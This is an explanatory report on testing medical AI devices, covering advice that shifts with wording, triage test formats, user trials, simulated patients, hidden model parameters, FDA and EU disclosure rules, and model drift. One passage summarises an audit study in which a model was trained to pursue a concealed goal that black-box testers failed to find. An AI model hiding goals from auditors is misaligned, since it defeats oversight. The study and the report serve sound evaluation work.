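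Changes to the input tended to shift the models' advice towards less care. Among patients who clinicians judged to need more than home care, wrong advice to stay at home became about 4 percentage points more common. Under most of the changes, the models also failed to recommend a needed clinician visit more often for women than for men. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a maker who reported only that figure would have missed these effects.

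A change in a model's advice is not an error if a doctor would have made the same change. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore had ten physicians make 7,356 judgements on original and reworded cases. GPT-4o, one of the five models tested, agreed with the physicians' majority view on 91.7% of the original cases, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. Its agreement fell by 10 percentage points when the patient's message used colourful language.

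The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the rewording. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points on these cases, averaged over changes of tone and gender. The other models' losses ranged from 1.3 points for MedGemma-27B to 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but the models' losses are more informative, because the selection favours the physicians by removing the cases on which their majority advice changed. MedGemma was the steadiest model but also the least accurate on the original cases, so a maker has to measure steadiness and accuracy separately.

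In this later experiment, the models tended to recommend too much care, and rewording often made that worse. The 2025 experiment had found a tendency towards too little care. The direction of the error seems to depend on the models and cases, so a standing instruction to be more cautious is unlikely to fix the problem.

### Changing the answer options

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", leaving the patient's story unchanged. A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. All six models did worse on the altered questions. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 81% to 43%, while that of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, fell only from 93% to 84%. The other reasoning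 model, o3-mini, lost 16 percentage points, and the remaining three lost between 26 and 37.

Bedi and colleagues attributed the drop to models relying on familiar patterns instead of reasoning through the case. Another possible explanation is that rejecting every listed option is harder than recognising a good one, and nobody gave the altered questions to doctors for comparison. The sample was also small, and the 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's loss ran from 3 to 19 points. Still, an exam score of 81% is a poor measure of a model that can lose half that score when one option changes.

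### The tests of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how well it sorted patients by urgency, or triaged them, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that also had findings such as blood results. They then varied four details in each version: the patient's race, sex, an obstacle to getting care, and a remark such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 versions, or 960 answers. Each answer had to rate urgency on a four-step scale from staying at home to going to the emergency department now.

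In the 30 cases where doctors accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency, the remarks raised the share of shifted answers from 3.3% to 13.3%. They had no significant effect where only one level was right, as one would expect if wording matters most near a boundary between levels. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect either, but the test was too small to rule out an effect. The results were compatible with ChatGPT Health underrating urgency anywhere from 8 percentage points less often to 14 percentage points more often for Black patients than for white patients.

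Adding normal test results changed the answer more abruptly. In one scenario, a 27-year-old described suicidal thoughts that included a method. ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 with normal ones. Normal blood results do not make such a patient safer. A maker that had tested only the variants without test results would have found that the banner appeared every time.

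The headline result was that ChatGPT Health underrated 52% of emergencies. This figure comes from four of the 60 cases, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much of this result came from the form of the test. The original instructions required a single letter for the level of urgency and did not allow clarifying questions. The researchers ran the 60 cases, without the 16 variations, on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that were current in early 2026. They varied both the wording of the case and the form of the answer. A physician checked that the patient-style versions kept the facts and the urgency of the originals.

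| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Emergencies underrated, four cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84% | 21% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 79% | 50% |

Average accuracy varied by less than six points between formats, but the error rate on emergencies was three times as high in the worst format as in the best. Part of that difference comes from the scoring. In the patient-style version, every free-text answer counted as underrating an emergency told the patient to be seen the same day, and many also said when to go straight to the emergency department. The two models that graded the answers scored only the main recommendation, so they classified this advice as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". A physician read 23 of the free-text answers, most of them hard to grade,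 and considered 20 safe. It is unclear how much of the difference the scoring explains, because the letter answers and the free-text answers came from separate runs, and the models may actually have given different advice.

The letter format can also create errors. In an earlier experiment by the same team, with a different asthma case, three models chose the emergency letter in 4, 6 and 0 of 25 runs. When they answered the same case in free text, all three recommended emergency care every time. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a letter-based score applies to a device that answers in sentences, or predict whether the score will be too high or too low.

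### When a changed answer is harmless

These experiments compare recommendations instead of text because two replies can give the same advice in almost entirely different words. A changed recommendation may also be harmless. In the borderline cases with an added remark, 30 of the 32 shifts in ChatGPT Health's recommendations stayed within the range doctors considered acceptable.

Sometimes a change in wording should change the advice. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two people who consulted GPT-4o about the same imaginary patient, who had bleeding around the brain. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. One called the headache "terrible", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. The other said the patient had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o advised immediate medical attention.

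Andrew Bean, who led the study, said that "very, very small words make very big differences", according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The word "suddenly" matters here because sudden onset is a classic sign of this kind of bleeding, and a doctor would also treat the two messages differently. The fault was in GPT-4o's answer to the vaguer message. It offered reassurance without asking how the headache had started, although a stiff neck and trouble with light were reason enough to ask.

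Test designers need to distinguish rewordings that keep the same facts, which should not change the advice, from rewordings that leave out an important fact. In the second case, a good device should ask for the missing fact, but a test that allows only one message cannot show whether it would.

### When members of the public write the messages

Researchers chose the model's input in all the experiments above, but members of the public chose it in a randomised trial that Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They recruited 1,298 people in Britain, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, and used ten scenarios written by doctors, such as a sudden severe headache or chest pain in pregnancy. Participants had to say what the illness might be and what to do about it, from treating themselves to calling an ambulance.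 The researchers assigned them at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any other source. Most of the control group used a search engine.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no participant in between.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | 34.5% at most | About 43% |
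| People using other sources | 47% | About 43% |

People with a chatbot identified conditions less often than people without one, and were no better at choosing what to do. The chat logs help to explain this. The models named a correct condition in 95% of cases when working alone, but in only 65% to 73% of cases when talking with participants, which is 22 to 30 percentage points lower. The rate fell by at least another 30 points because participants often did not give a correct condition as an answer even when the model had named it.

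Much of the earlier loss came from incomplete messages. One participant reported an hour of severe stomach pains without saying where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion when the right answer was gallstones. The Star attributed about half of all mistakes to such missing information. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that people tend to tell their story in pieces. They may not know which pieces matter. The later loss had more to do with the replies. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes answers that mixed good and bad recommendations, which participants struggled to tell apart.

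A maker could detect the earlier loss by testing the model on realistic messages, but the later loss depends on what readers do with the model's replies, so a test that scores only the replies can't detect it. Exam scores were a poor guide to either loss. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models' scores on multiple-choice questions were higher than the results of people using the models, and exam scores above 80% sometimes corresponded to user results below 20%.

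However, the models chose the right action only 56% of the time even when given the full scenario, so most of the shortfall in choosing an action was present before any member of the public got involved.

Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise online that the figures for the models "alone" are somewhat misleading, because people with expertise had probably formulated the queries. If so, the trial compared skilled users with ordinary ones. Reviewers still need that comparison, since skilled users usually write the test cases and ordinary ones use the device. Ethan Goh of Stanford University pointed out that the participants were describing made-up illnesses. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly, and the trial cannot show which.

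### Can a simulated patient take their place?

Trials with 1,300 people are slow, so developers often have a second language model play the patient. It receives a case and chats with the device, and developers can run thousands of these conversations overnight. Their usefulness depends on whether the simulated patient makes the mistakes that real patients make.

Simulated patients seem, by default, to make fewer mistakes than real ones. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, six models diagnosed 1,273 exam cases from the complete text or in conversation with a simulated patient. An ordinary conversation changed their accuracy by at most six points. At the same stage of the Oxford trial, conversations with real people lowered accuracy by 22 to 30 points. The comparison is rough because the models and cases differed, but it suggests that the simulated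 patients were passing on nearly everything the model needed. When the researchers gave the simulated patients cognitive biases, accuracy fell markedly in all six models.

Evidence from outside medicine supports this. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 models that played the user in the same tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike in style, and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. AI agents succeeded more often with the simulated users than with the people. The simulated users also rated the agents more favorably, which matters if a maker has them grade the conversation as well.

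Simulated conversations can be convincing individually and still make an unrealistic test. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that a judge who reads simulated dialogues one at a time may miss patterns that appear only across the whole set. If every simulated patient mentions in the first message when the pain began, each dialogue looks plausible, but the set as a whole is unrealistic. To address this, the paper puts simulated users in the same situations as real ones and compares the two groups, using about 1,000 real conversations.

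The Oxford trial produced 1,800 conversations between people and models, and *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) has already used some of them to rate the models' bedside manner. A maker could run its simulated patient through the trial's ten scenarios and check how often it omits what real participants omitted. But ten scenarios are a small sample, and users of a new kind of device may write quite differently.

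Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose fixing the patient's answers in advance rather than having a generative model play the patient, so that the device can ask questions and get the same facts each time. In their test, 60% of the free-text answers made urgent care depend on something the model did not know, such as a glucose reading, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. A scripted patient could answer such questions, but it would not misread the device's reply or lose interest halfway, as a person might, so it could replace only part of a trial like Oxford's.

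### Have newer models become steadier?

The Oxford trial used models from 2024. OpenAI told reporters that it had since retired the version of ChatGPT in the study. It also said its newer models answered health questions much better and asked follow-up questions about six times as often. If so, the additional questions address one of the main failures in the trial. But the figures are the company's own, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with newer models.

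Research on medical language models lags behind model releases. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 publications and found that, by the second quarter of 2026, the newest model named in a study was on average about 18 months old when the study appeared. Rewording experiments also lag. The September 2026 comparison with physicians included GPT-4o, and *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) left frontier and reasoning models to future work. Without a study that tests old and new models on the same rewordings, nobody can say how much sensitivity to wording has fallen.

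The best evidence on newer models, from Fraile Navarro and colleagues, shows that the effect of wording depends on the kind of case. When the description of diabetic ketoacidosis included laboratory results, all six models sent the patient to the emergency department in every run, regardless of the wording or answer format. Without the results, they still did so every time they had to answer the patient-style message by choosing a letter. When they answered in free text, they did so in three to six of 12 runs, depending on which model graded the answers. Models also seem more reliable on textbook emergencies. ChatGPT Health did not underrate the urgency of any of 128 descriptions of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis or a torn aorta.

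Models still differ widely. The same team gave two of the newer models all 16 variants of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases without test results. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus did so for 7 of the 16 asthma variants and 9 of the ketoacidosis variants, and its answers varied most when the message included a remark such as a friend's reassurance. The team collected one answer per variant, so chance may explain some of that variation.

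Longer reasoning does not reliably protect a model against changes in wording either. DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest drop in performance on the altered exam questions, but DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller model from the same family, had the largest drop when researchers reworded patients' messages.

It would help if a model could flag its unreliable answers. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to give advice and rate its confidence. The messages contained every fact needed for the right decision, which is more than the Oxford participants usually supplied. The chatbots underrated the urgency of 23 emergencies and reported high confidence in all 23 cases.

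## What can a reviewer not do when the model's parameters are hidden?

The researchers who tested the effect of wording sent messages to the models and read the replies, which testers call black-box access. A tester with white-box access can also read a model's parameters and follow the calculation behind each word. In its 2024 briefing, FDA called evaluating every input "especially unfeasible" when the developer of a third-party model does not openly disclose the model's parameters.

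Parameters are only one of the things a developer may keep secret, and each secret gets in the way of different checks.

| What the developer keeps secret | What a tester cannot do, or can do only with difficulty |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Rerun a frozen copy; use the model's internal signals to search for failures; estimate the probability of rare replies from inside the model |
| Sampling settings | Repeat a test under the conditions of real use |
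| Architecture | Tell whether one model or several produce the answers |
| Training data | Check whether the model has already seen the test questions; trace a bias to its source |
| Safety filters | Tell whether the model or a separate program stopped a harmful reply |

Sampling settings are usually the smallest problem, because the device maker can often choose them. Architecture matters if, for example, the developer's service sends easy questions to a smaller model. A tester who doesn't know this may take one model's results as evidence about the other.

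A tester who sees only how often dangerous replies reach users can't tell how much of the safety comes from filters, which are programs that screen messages and replies. Suppose a model writes a dangerous reply 1% of the time and a filter blocks 95% of those replies. Users then see a dangerous reply once in 2,000 messages. If the developer later loosens the filter so that it blocks only 80%, users see dangerous replies four times as often, even though the model is the same.

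### Rerunning a frozen copy

A reviewer who doesn't have the model's parameters cannot repeat the device maker's tests a year later, or replay the conversation that came before an injury, unless the developer still offers the same version. With a copy of the parameters and suitable computers, the reviewer could do both even after the developer withdrew that version. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters is a 140-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable drive.

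The Oxford trial included Llama 3, whose parameters Meta published, and a version of ChatGPT, whose parameters OpenAI kept hidden. Anyone with a copy of Llama 3 can run the participants' messages through it again, but outsiders cannot do the same with that version of ChatGPT because OpenAI has retired it.

Frozen parameters do not guarantee identical answers, even at a temperature of zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request 1,000 times to a model with public parameters and got 80 different replies. The server processed requests in groups, and the size of the group affected how it rounded numbers. When the team changed the software to remove that effect, all 1,000 replies were identical. A device maker could make the same change if it ran the model itself, but not if it rented the model from someone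 else.

### Searching for failures from inside

Suppose a model replies safely to a 20-word message, and a tester wants to know whether changing one word would produce a dangerous reply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about a million possible changes. A tester who can't see the parameters has to guess which ones to try. With the parameters, the tester can calculate a gradient, which gives a rough estimate of how much each change would raise or lower the probability of the dangerous reply, and can then test the changes with the highest estimated risk first.

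Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers who can see inside a model find failures more efficiently and have a better chance of explaining them. They also wanted auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the parameters and the training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only send messages to the model and did not find the goal. Four teams are a small sample, and because the successful teams had both the parameters and the training data, the experiment can't show how much the parameters contributed.

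Testers can still find failures without access to a model's parameters. For example, researchers without that access found that typing errors changed GPT-4's medical advice. Access is more valuable when failures are too rare for ordinary testing to find.

### Estimating the probability of a rare reply

A tester who can see the probability of each token can multiply them to get the probability of a whole sentence. Suppose a harmful sentence has ten tokens, and the model gives each a probability of 0.3 given the tokens before it. The sentence has a probability of 0.3¹⁰, or about 1 in 170,000. The tester can calculate this with one pass through the model. A tester who sees only finished replies would need about 170,000 runs, on average, to see the sentence once.

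Some developers provide token probabilities without publishing the parameters, which is enough for this check. But the check covers only one sentence in reply to one message, and a reviewer usually wants to know how often real users' messages will get a bad reply.

Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of that problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They took small models with one, two or four layers and asked how often each would rank a chosen token first on inputs from a specified source. They used about four billion random inputs to establish the true rates, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, too few for random sampling to produce most of these events even once.

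The best methods used gradients to steer the sampling towards inputs that favoured the chosen token, then corrected for the steering. This is called importance sampling. If a kind of message makes up a share p of real use and a share q of the test, each failure on such a message counts as p/q of a failure. Suppose internal signals point to a kind of message that makes up 1 in 10,000 in real use. A tester makes it half of a 1,000-message test, and 100 of those 500 messages fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated overall rate is

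100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002

or 1 in 50,000. A random sample of 1,000 would most likely have contained no message of this kind.

The other 500 test messages are ordinary. Even if none of them causes a failure, the failure rate among ordinary messages could still be as high as 0.6%, by the rule of three. Importance sampling can therefore measure a rare danger that the tester has located, but it gives only weak assurance that there are no others. Wu and Hilton also used tiny models and knew exactly where the inputs came from, which the maker of a new chatbot does not.

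### Looking into the training data

A reviewer cannot tell from published parameters what data a model learned from. The reviewer would need that data to check whether it included test questions, which would make a test score misleading. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) could run this check in *MeditronFO* because they built medical models from data that they also released. They searched 600,361 training examples for runs of words that also appeared in their tests, and removed 4,197 (0.7%). Of these, 2,856 overlapped with test questions from one exam collection, MedMCQA. This kind of search finds copied wording but can miss rephrased questions.

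A maker that knows nothing about a model's training data can still measure whether a device gives worse advice to women, but will struggle to find out why. FDA warned that such biases may be especially hard for makers to identify or reduce in a foundation model, because its training data may be poorly controlled.

In the MeditronFO project, four clinicians could see the instructions that a model had followed to write practice questions. One instruction told it to avoid "outdated" treatments. The clinicians narrowed this instruction because an older treatment may be the right one in a hospital with few resources. They also removed wording that assumed an American setting. A maker with a finished model and no record of its training could have noticed the resulting bias but could not have seen the instruction that caused it.

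The data can be accessible without anyone having read all of it. One clinician checked 60 examples from an early version of the MeditronFO collection and rejected 16.7%. The MeditronFO team then changed its process to prevent the errors found. It also had two language models check samples of the data, but when tested against known errors, they caught only three of six factual mistakes and one of four hallucinations. Reading all 533,888 examples in the final collection would take nearly 9,000 hours at one minute each.

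### Would disclosure make full testing possible?

Publishing the parameters would not change the number of possible messages, but it would make it possible in principle to cover them all with a mathematical proof, which requires the parameters, instead of running each one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave proofs of this kind for experimental networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had five numerical inputs and 300 artificial neurons. Each neuron could be on or off, giving up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations, and the method ruled out large groups of them at once. The paper also showed that problems of this type are NP-complete, so the work can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

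Later tools can handle networks with millions of parameters, typically to prove that tiny changes to one image do not change its label. They have not scaled to proving how a language model with billions of parameters will respond to every message. Even a much faster method would need an exact statement of what to prove, and "never falsely reassure a patient who has warning signs" does not translate into numbers the way "never advise a turn towards the other aircraft" does.

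FDA's claim is therefore wrong if it means that disclosing the parameters would make exhaustive testing feasible. It is right in the weaker sense that disclosure would help testers. A tester with the parameters can search for failures more efficiently, estimate how often some rare ones occur, and repeat a test on the same model. The tester could also run many copies at once, although clinicians would still have to grade the replies.

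The disclosure also does not have to be open, as FDA's wording implies. Casper and colleagues described safeguards under which a developer could let auditors examine a model without giving them a copy, such as keeping it on the developer's own machines. FDA usually judges a device from tests its maker has run, so the maker would need this access at least as much as the reviewer.

### What outside testers ran into

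For some tests, other hidden information matters more than the parameters. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) set out to test whether consumer chatbots give different health advice to different people. They were looking for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users instead of correcting them. They invented users who differed in location, beliefs and social circumstances, and adapted questionnaires on subjects such as vaccination into conversations. They reported the obstacles they met but no measurements of sycophancy.

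The team did not know which facts about a user could affect a reply. The services don't disclose whether answers depend on location, account history, earlier conversations or subscription type, and a tester cannot always fully reset a session. If two invented patients get different advice, the cause might be personalisation, a safety filter or chance. Terms of service, message limits and systems that block automated users limited large-scale testing. The developers' APIs were easier to use, but might leave out the personalisation that the team wanted to study. The products also changed without version numbers that outsiders could trace.

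Simple factual questions drew stable answers, which hid problems that appeared later in a conversation, and an accuracy score missed replies that were true but too reassuring. Neither difficulty was due to secrecy about the model.

Published parameters would have let the team run a fixed version of the model as often as it liked, but would not have shown what the finished product adds to each prompt. Gorijavolu and colleagues ask instead for stable version numbers, legal protection for researchers, and disclosure of the kinds of user information that influence health answers. A device maker should already have much of this information about its own product, and can negotiate with the model developer for the rest.

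### The price of a fully open model

A maker could avoid secrecy by choosing a more open model. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters but not necessarily the training data, while developers of fully open models also publish the data and training code. The MeditronFO team trained several fully open models further on medical questions and released everything. To measure any loss in performance, the team gave the same medical training to Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, and compared the results with MedGemma-27B, Google's medical version.

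| Model | What anyone can inspect | Average on five medical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B, before medical training | Parameters, code and data | 48.4% |
| Apertus-70B-MeditronFO | Parameters, code and data | 54.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B-MeditronFO | Parameters, plus code and data for the medical training | 58.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | Parameters | 63.8% |

The best fully open model scored 9 points below MedGemma, despite having more than twice as many parameters. About 4 of those points separate the two models that had the same medical training, which suggests that the fully open one started from a weaker model. The gap to the best models a maker could rent may be larger.

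Five tests are a narrow basis for comparison. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also had three language models choose between pairs of answers to difficult clinician-written cases. MedGemma beat the fully open model, but the retrained Gemma won 57% of its comparisons with MedGemma, counting a tie as half a win. By that measure, publishing the medical training data did not require accepting worse performance. The language models' choices agreed only moderately with those of clinicians.

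Medical training also made four of the six models, including Gemma, worse at following instructions, lowering their scores on a standard test by 18 to 31 points. The likely cause is therefore the training method rather than the models' openness. The decline would still matter to a device maker, which relies on standing instructions to keep a model to its intended task.

The project is also less open in one respect than its name suggests. The model that wrote the training answers, gpt-oss-120b, has public parameters but undisclosed training data, so an auditor can read every answer it gave but cannot find out where its mistakes came from. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) raises the same concern about models built from other models, citing a video-captioning system that combines several.

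For many makers, an open-weight model would be a reasonable compromise. A reviewer could do every check in the first row of the table of secrets, and an open-weight model can score higher than the fully open models, as MedGemma does. But the maker would have to run the model itself, and questions about the original training data would stay unanswered.

### Responsibility for software the maker cannot inspect

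Device makers used other companies' software long before generative AI. FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software covers ready-made components such as operating systems. The device maker remains responsible for these components even though it does not control them. It must identify each component and its version, explain what it does in the device, show that it works there, and plan how to keep track of it.

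This arrangement works best when a maker can find a component's faults by testing the finished device. For higher-risk uses, the guidance recommends that the maker audit how the supplier developed the software, and warns that software that cannot be audited this way may be unsuitable. If applied strictly, this advice could keep closed foundation models out of the riskiest devices.

FDA has not said how strictly it would apply the advice to foundation models. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the agency's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices did not directly address third-party or open-source foundation models. In its 2026 discussion paper, FDA favors evaluating "the final user-facing device", not the foundation model alone, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

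Several groups of doctors and hospitals are lobbying FDA to hold technology companies, rather than themselves, responsible, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). They argue that those who make the tools are best placed to evaluate them. With a rented model, though, the knowledge needed for that evaluation is split between two companies. The device maker knows the patients and the intended use, while the model developer knows the training data and the filters.

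A contract can give a device maker some of what the model's supplier knows. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) advises makers to review their rights to audit the supplier, keep the model version fixed and receive notice of updates. A small device maker may struggle to get such terms from a large model developer.

### A confidential file for FDA

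FDA's 2026 discussion paper raises the possibility of a Foundation Model Device Master File. The model developer, or a company that hosts the model, would send confidential information directly to FDA. A device maker could then refer to the file in its own submission, with the developer's permission, without seeing its contents. In Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares the model developer to a gel capsule supplier that may not want to share its recipe with a drug company, although FDA needs the recipe to assess the drug.

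FDA already has a master file programme for devices. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares submissions for device makers, reports that FDA staff suggested using it for a foundation model as early as 2024.

The proposed file would describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, the uses it supports, and its known limitations and failures. It would also include results on health-related tests, broken down by subgroup, and describe the safety filters, whether logs are available, and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Reviewers could read the file once and use it for every device built on the same model.

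Neither Innolitics nor Hall Render lists the parameters among the file's contents. A file without them could help a reviewer judge a possible source of bias or see how much safety depends on a filter, but it would not allow anyone to rerun a frozen copy of the model or use gradients to search for failures. A statement of where the training data came from would also be too general to show whether the data included a particular test question.

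If the file shows that a model often misreads doses for children, the reviewer would know but the device maker might not, because the file is confidential. Yet the maker has to design around the fault and would remain responsible for the finished device despite the filing. The filing would also not authorise the foundation model for any medical use.

The developer would gain little from this work, because most of the benefit would go to device makers. FDA refers to developers' "limited incentive to disclose" in a question about what would make a voluntary file useful. A supplier of gel capsules depends on drug companies for business, whereas a foundation model developer has customers across industries. The developer would have to prepare the file, risk a leak of trade secrets and perhaps promise notice of updates that it would prefer to make freely.

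Innolitics is more hopeful, and thinks a developer could use such disclosure to stand out from competitors. That seems most plausible for developers who already seek medical customers. FDA can also create demand for disclosure indirectly, by refusing devices whose makers have not supplied enough evidence. If it did so for high-risk devices with undocumented models, device makers would have a strong reason to choose suppliers who file, though they might end up with weaker models.

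Some comments FDA received would make such files less important. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the agency to concentrate on demonstrated performance, reliability and safety in the intended use. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and foundation model developers, wants each evaluation to identify where a device works reliably, where it does not and what remains uncertain. Performance tests are essential, but they need very large samples to find rare failures, which is why access to a model's internals is attractive.

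### The duty to document in EU law

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act makes part of this disclosure compulsory. Developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that intend to build the models into their own AI systems. The documentation must explain each model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their legal duties.

An annex to the Act lists the minimum that developers must document, including the tasks the model is meant for, its architecture and number of parameters, the inputs and outputs it can handle, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers must also publish a summary of their training content. The Act does not require them to disclose the parameters' values, and it protects trade secrets.

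Unlike FDA's proposed master file, the EU documentation goes to the company that builds the product, so a device maker can use it when choosing a model and planning tests. But it doesn't have to describe the health-specific failures or report the subgroup results that FDA has in mind, because the Act's requirements cover models for every kind of use.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of free and open-source models with public parameters do not have to supply this documentation unless the model is powerful enough to fall into the Act's category of systemic risk. They must still publish the summary of training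 content.

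## What happens to the evidence when the supplier changes the model?

A maker's test results describe the device as it was when it was tested. If the software runs on the maker's own computers, patients get that same device until the maker changes it. But a device built on a foundation model that a supplier hosts can change at any time, because the supplier can alter the model or the systems around it without asking the maker.

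### Locked and unlocked models

A locked model, in FDA's sense, gives repeatable answers and does not change with use, while an unlocked model keeps changing after release. FDA noted in its 2024 briefing that a foundation model can be either, depending on how its developer deploys it, so the device maker may not get to decide.

Either part of that definition can be true without the other. A frozen generative model can still give different answers to the same input, while a model that its supplier replaces every month may answer consistently between replacements. Replacement weakens premarket evidence more than random variation does, because a maker can measure and report random variation before sale, but nobody can test a version that does not exist yet.

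A generative model can meet even the strict definition if the maker controls the server. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) ran an open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, with random word choice switched off and the kind of rounding fix that Thinking Machines Lab had used. Each of 70 prompts was run ten times over two days and got the same reply every time, byte for byte. In a test with several requests at once, the fix made the run 18% longer. Suzuki did not measure whether the replies were right.

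In November 2024, FDA said it had authorised no unlocked AI-enabled device. It is unclear whether that was still true in December 2026. FDA has since authorised at least one device that uses a language model, a product from UpDoc that, according to Innolitics, it cleared through the 510(k) route on 23 December 2025. The model conducts the conversation, with a fixed protocol underneath and a clinician supervising. This clearance does not settle the question, because a device can use a language model whose parameters never change.

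### How a device can change while its maker does nothing

The most obvious change is a new version of the model under the old name. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) cites an early example from Chen and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 in March and June 2023. Its accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved greatly. A swing that large may reflect a change in the model's default answer more than a lost ability, though a device maker would have to deal with either. If every number on a test list is prime, a model's score drops from 100% to zero when it switches from always answering "prime" to always answering "not prime".

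The change can also be sudden. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) repeatedly measured how well a GPT model, accessed through its supplier's service, predicted the properties of materials. When the supplier changed the service on 20 November 2024, the model's typical prediction error shifted by nearly half a unit within a day.

A supplier can change what users read without changing the model. Gorijavolu and colleagues list other parts of the system that affect the output: the hidden instructions that come before the user's message, the filters, the memory features and the rules that decide which model answers a question. In consumer products, any of these may change without notice.

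Suppliers can save money by lowering a model's numerical precision. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of 16 shrinks a 140-gigabyte model to 35 gigabytes, so it needs far less hardware to run. But four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software has to round every parameter, which changes the scores it uses to pick each word.

Moving the same model to another type of processor can also change its answers. Suzuki moved an entire document-checking system from one type of Nvidia processor to another, keeping the software and settings the same. The model received identical prompts for 650 items, and its verdict changed on 30 of them (4.6%). Two machines with the new processor type gave exactly the same results, so the changes came from the processor type rather than chance.

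Finally, the supplier may withdraw the version that the maker tested. According to Suzuki, suppliers retire hosted versions on a few months' notice. EU law requires makers to keep a device's technical documentation for at least ten years, or 15 for an implant, so the documentation can describe a model that has been unavailable for years.

### Sending the same request twice

Before looking for changes, a maker needs to know how much a service varies when nothing has changed. In *Same Prompt, Different Answer* (2026), Rover, Siqueira and colleagues ran 4,104 experiments across eight models and five providers. They used settings that should make replies repeatable, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed, the number that starts the random choices. Rented models repeated their replies exactly 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models on the researchers' own machines. The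 team attributed the gap to the complexity of commercial systems, because cloud hosting alone did not explain it.

The differing replies scored above 0.97 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. That is only partly reassuring for a medical device, because a reply that adds "not" before "urgent" shares nearly all its words with the original.

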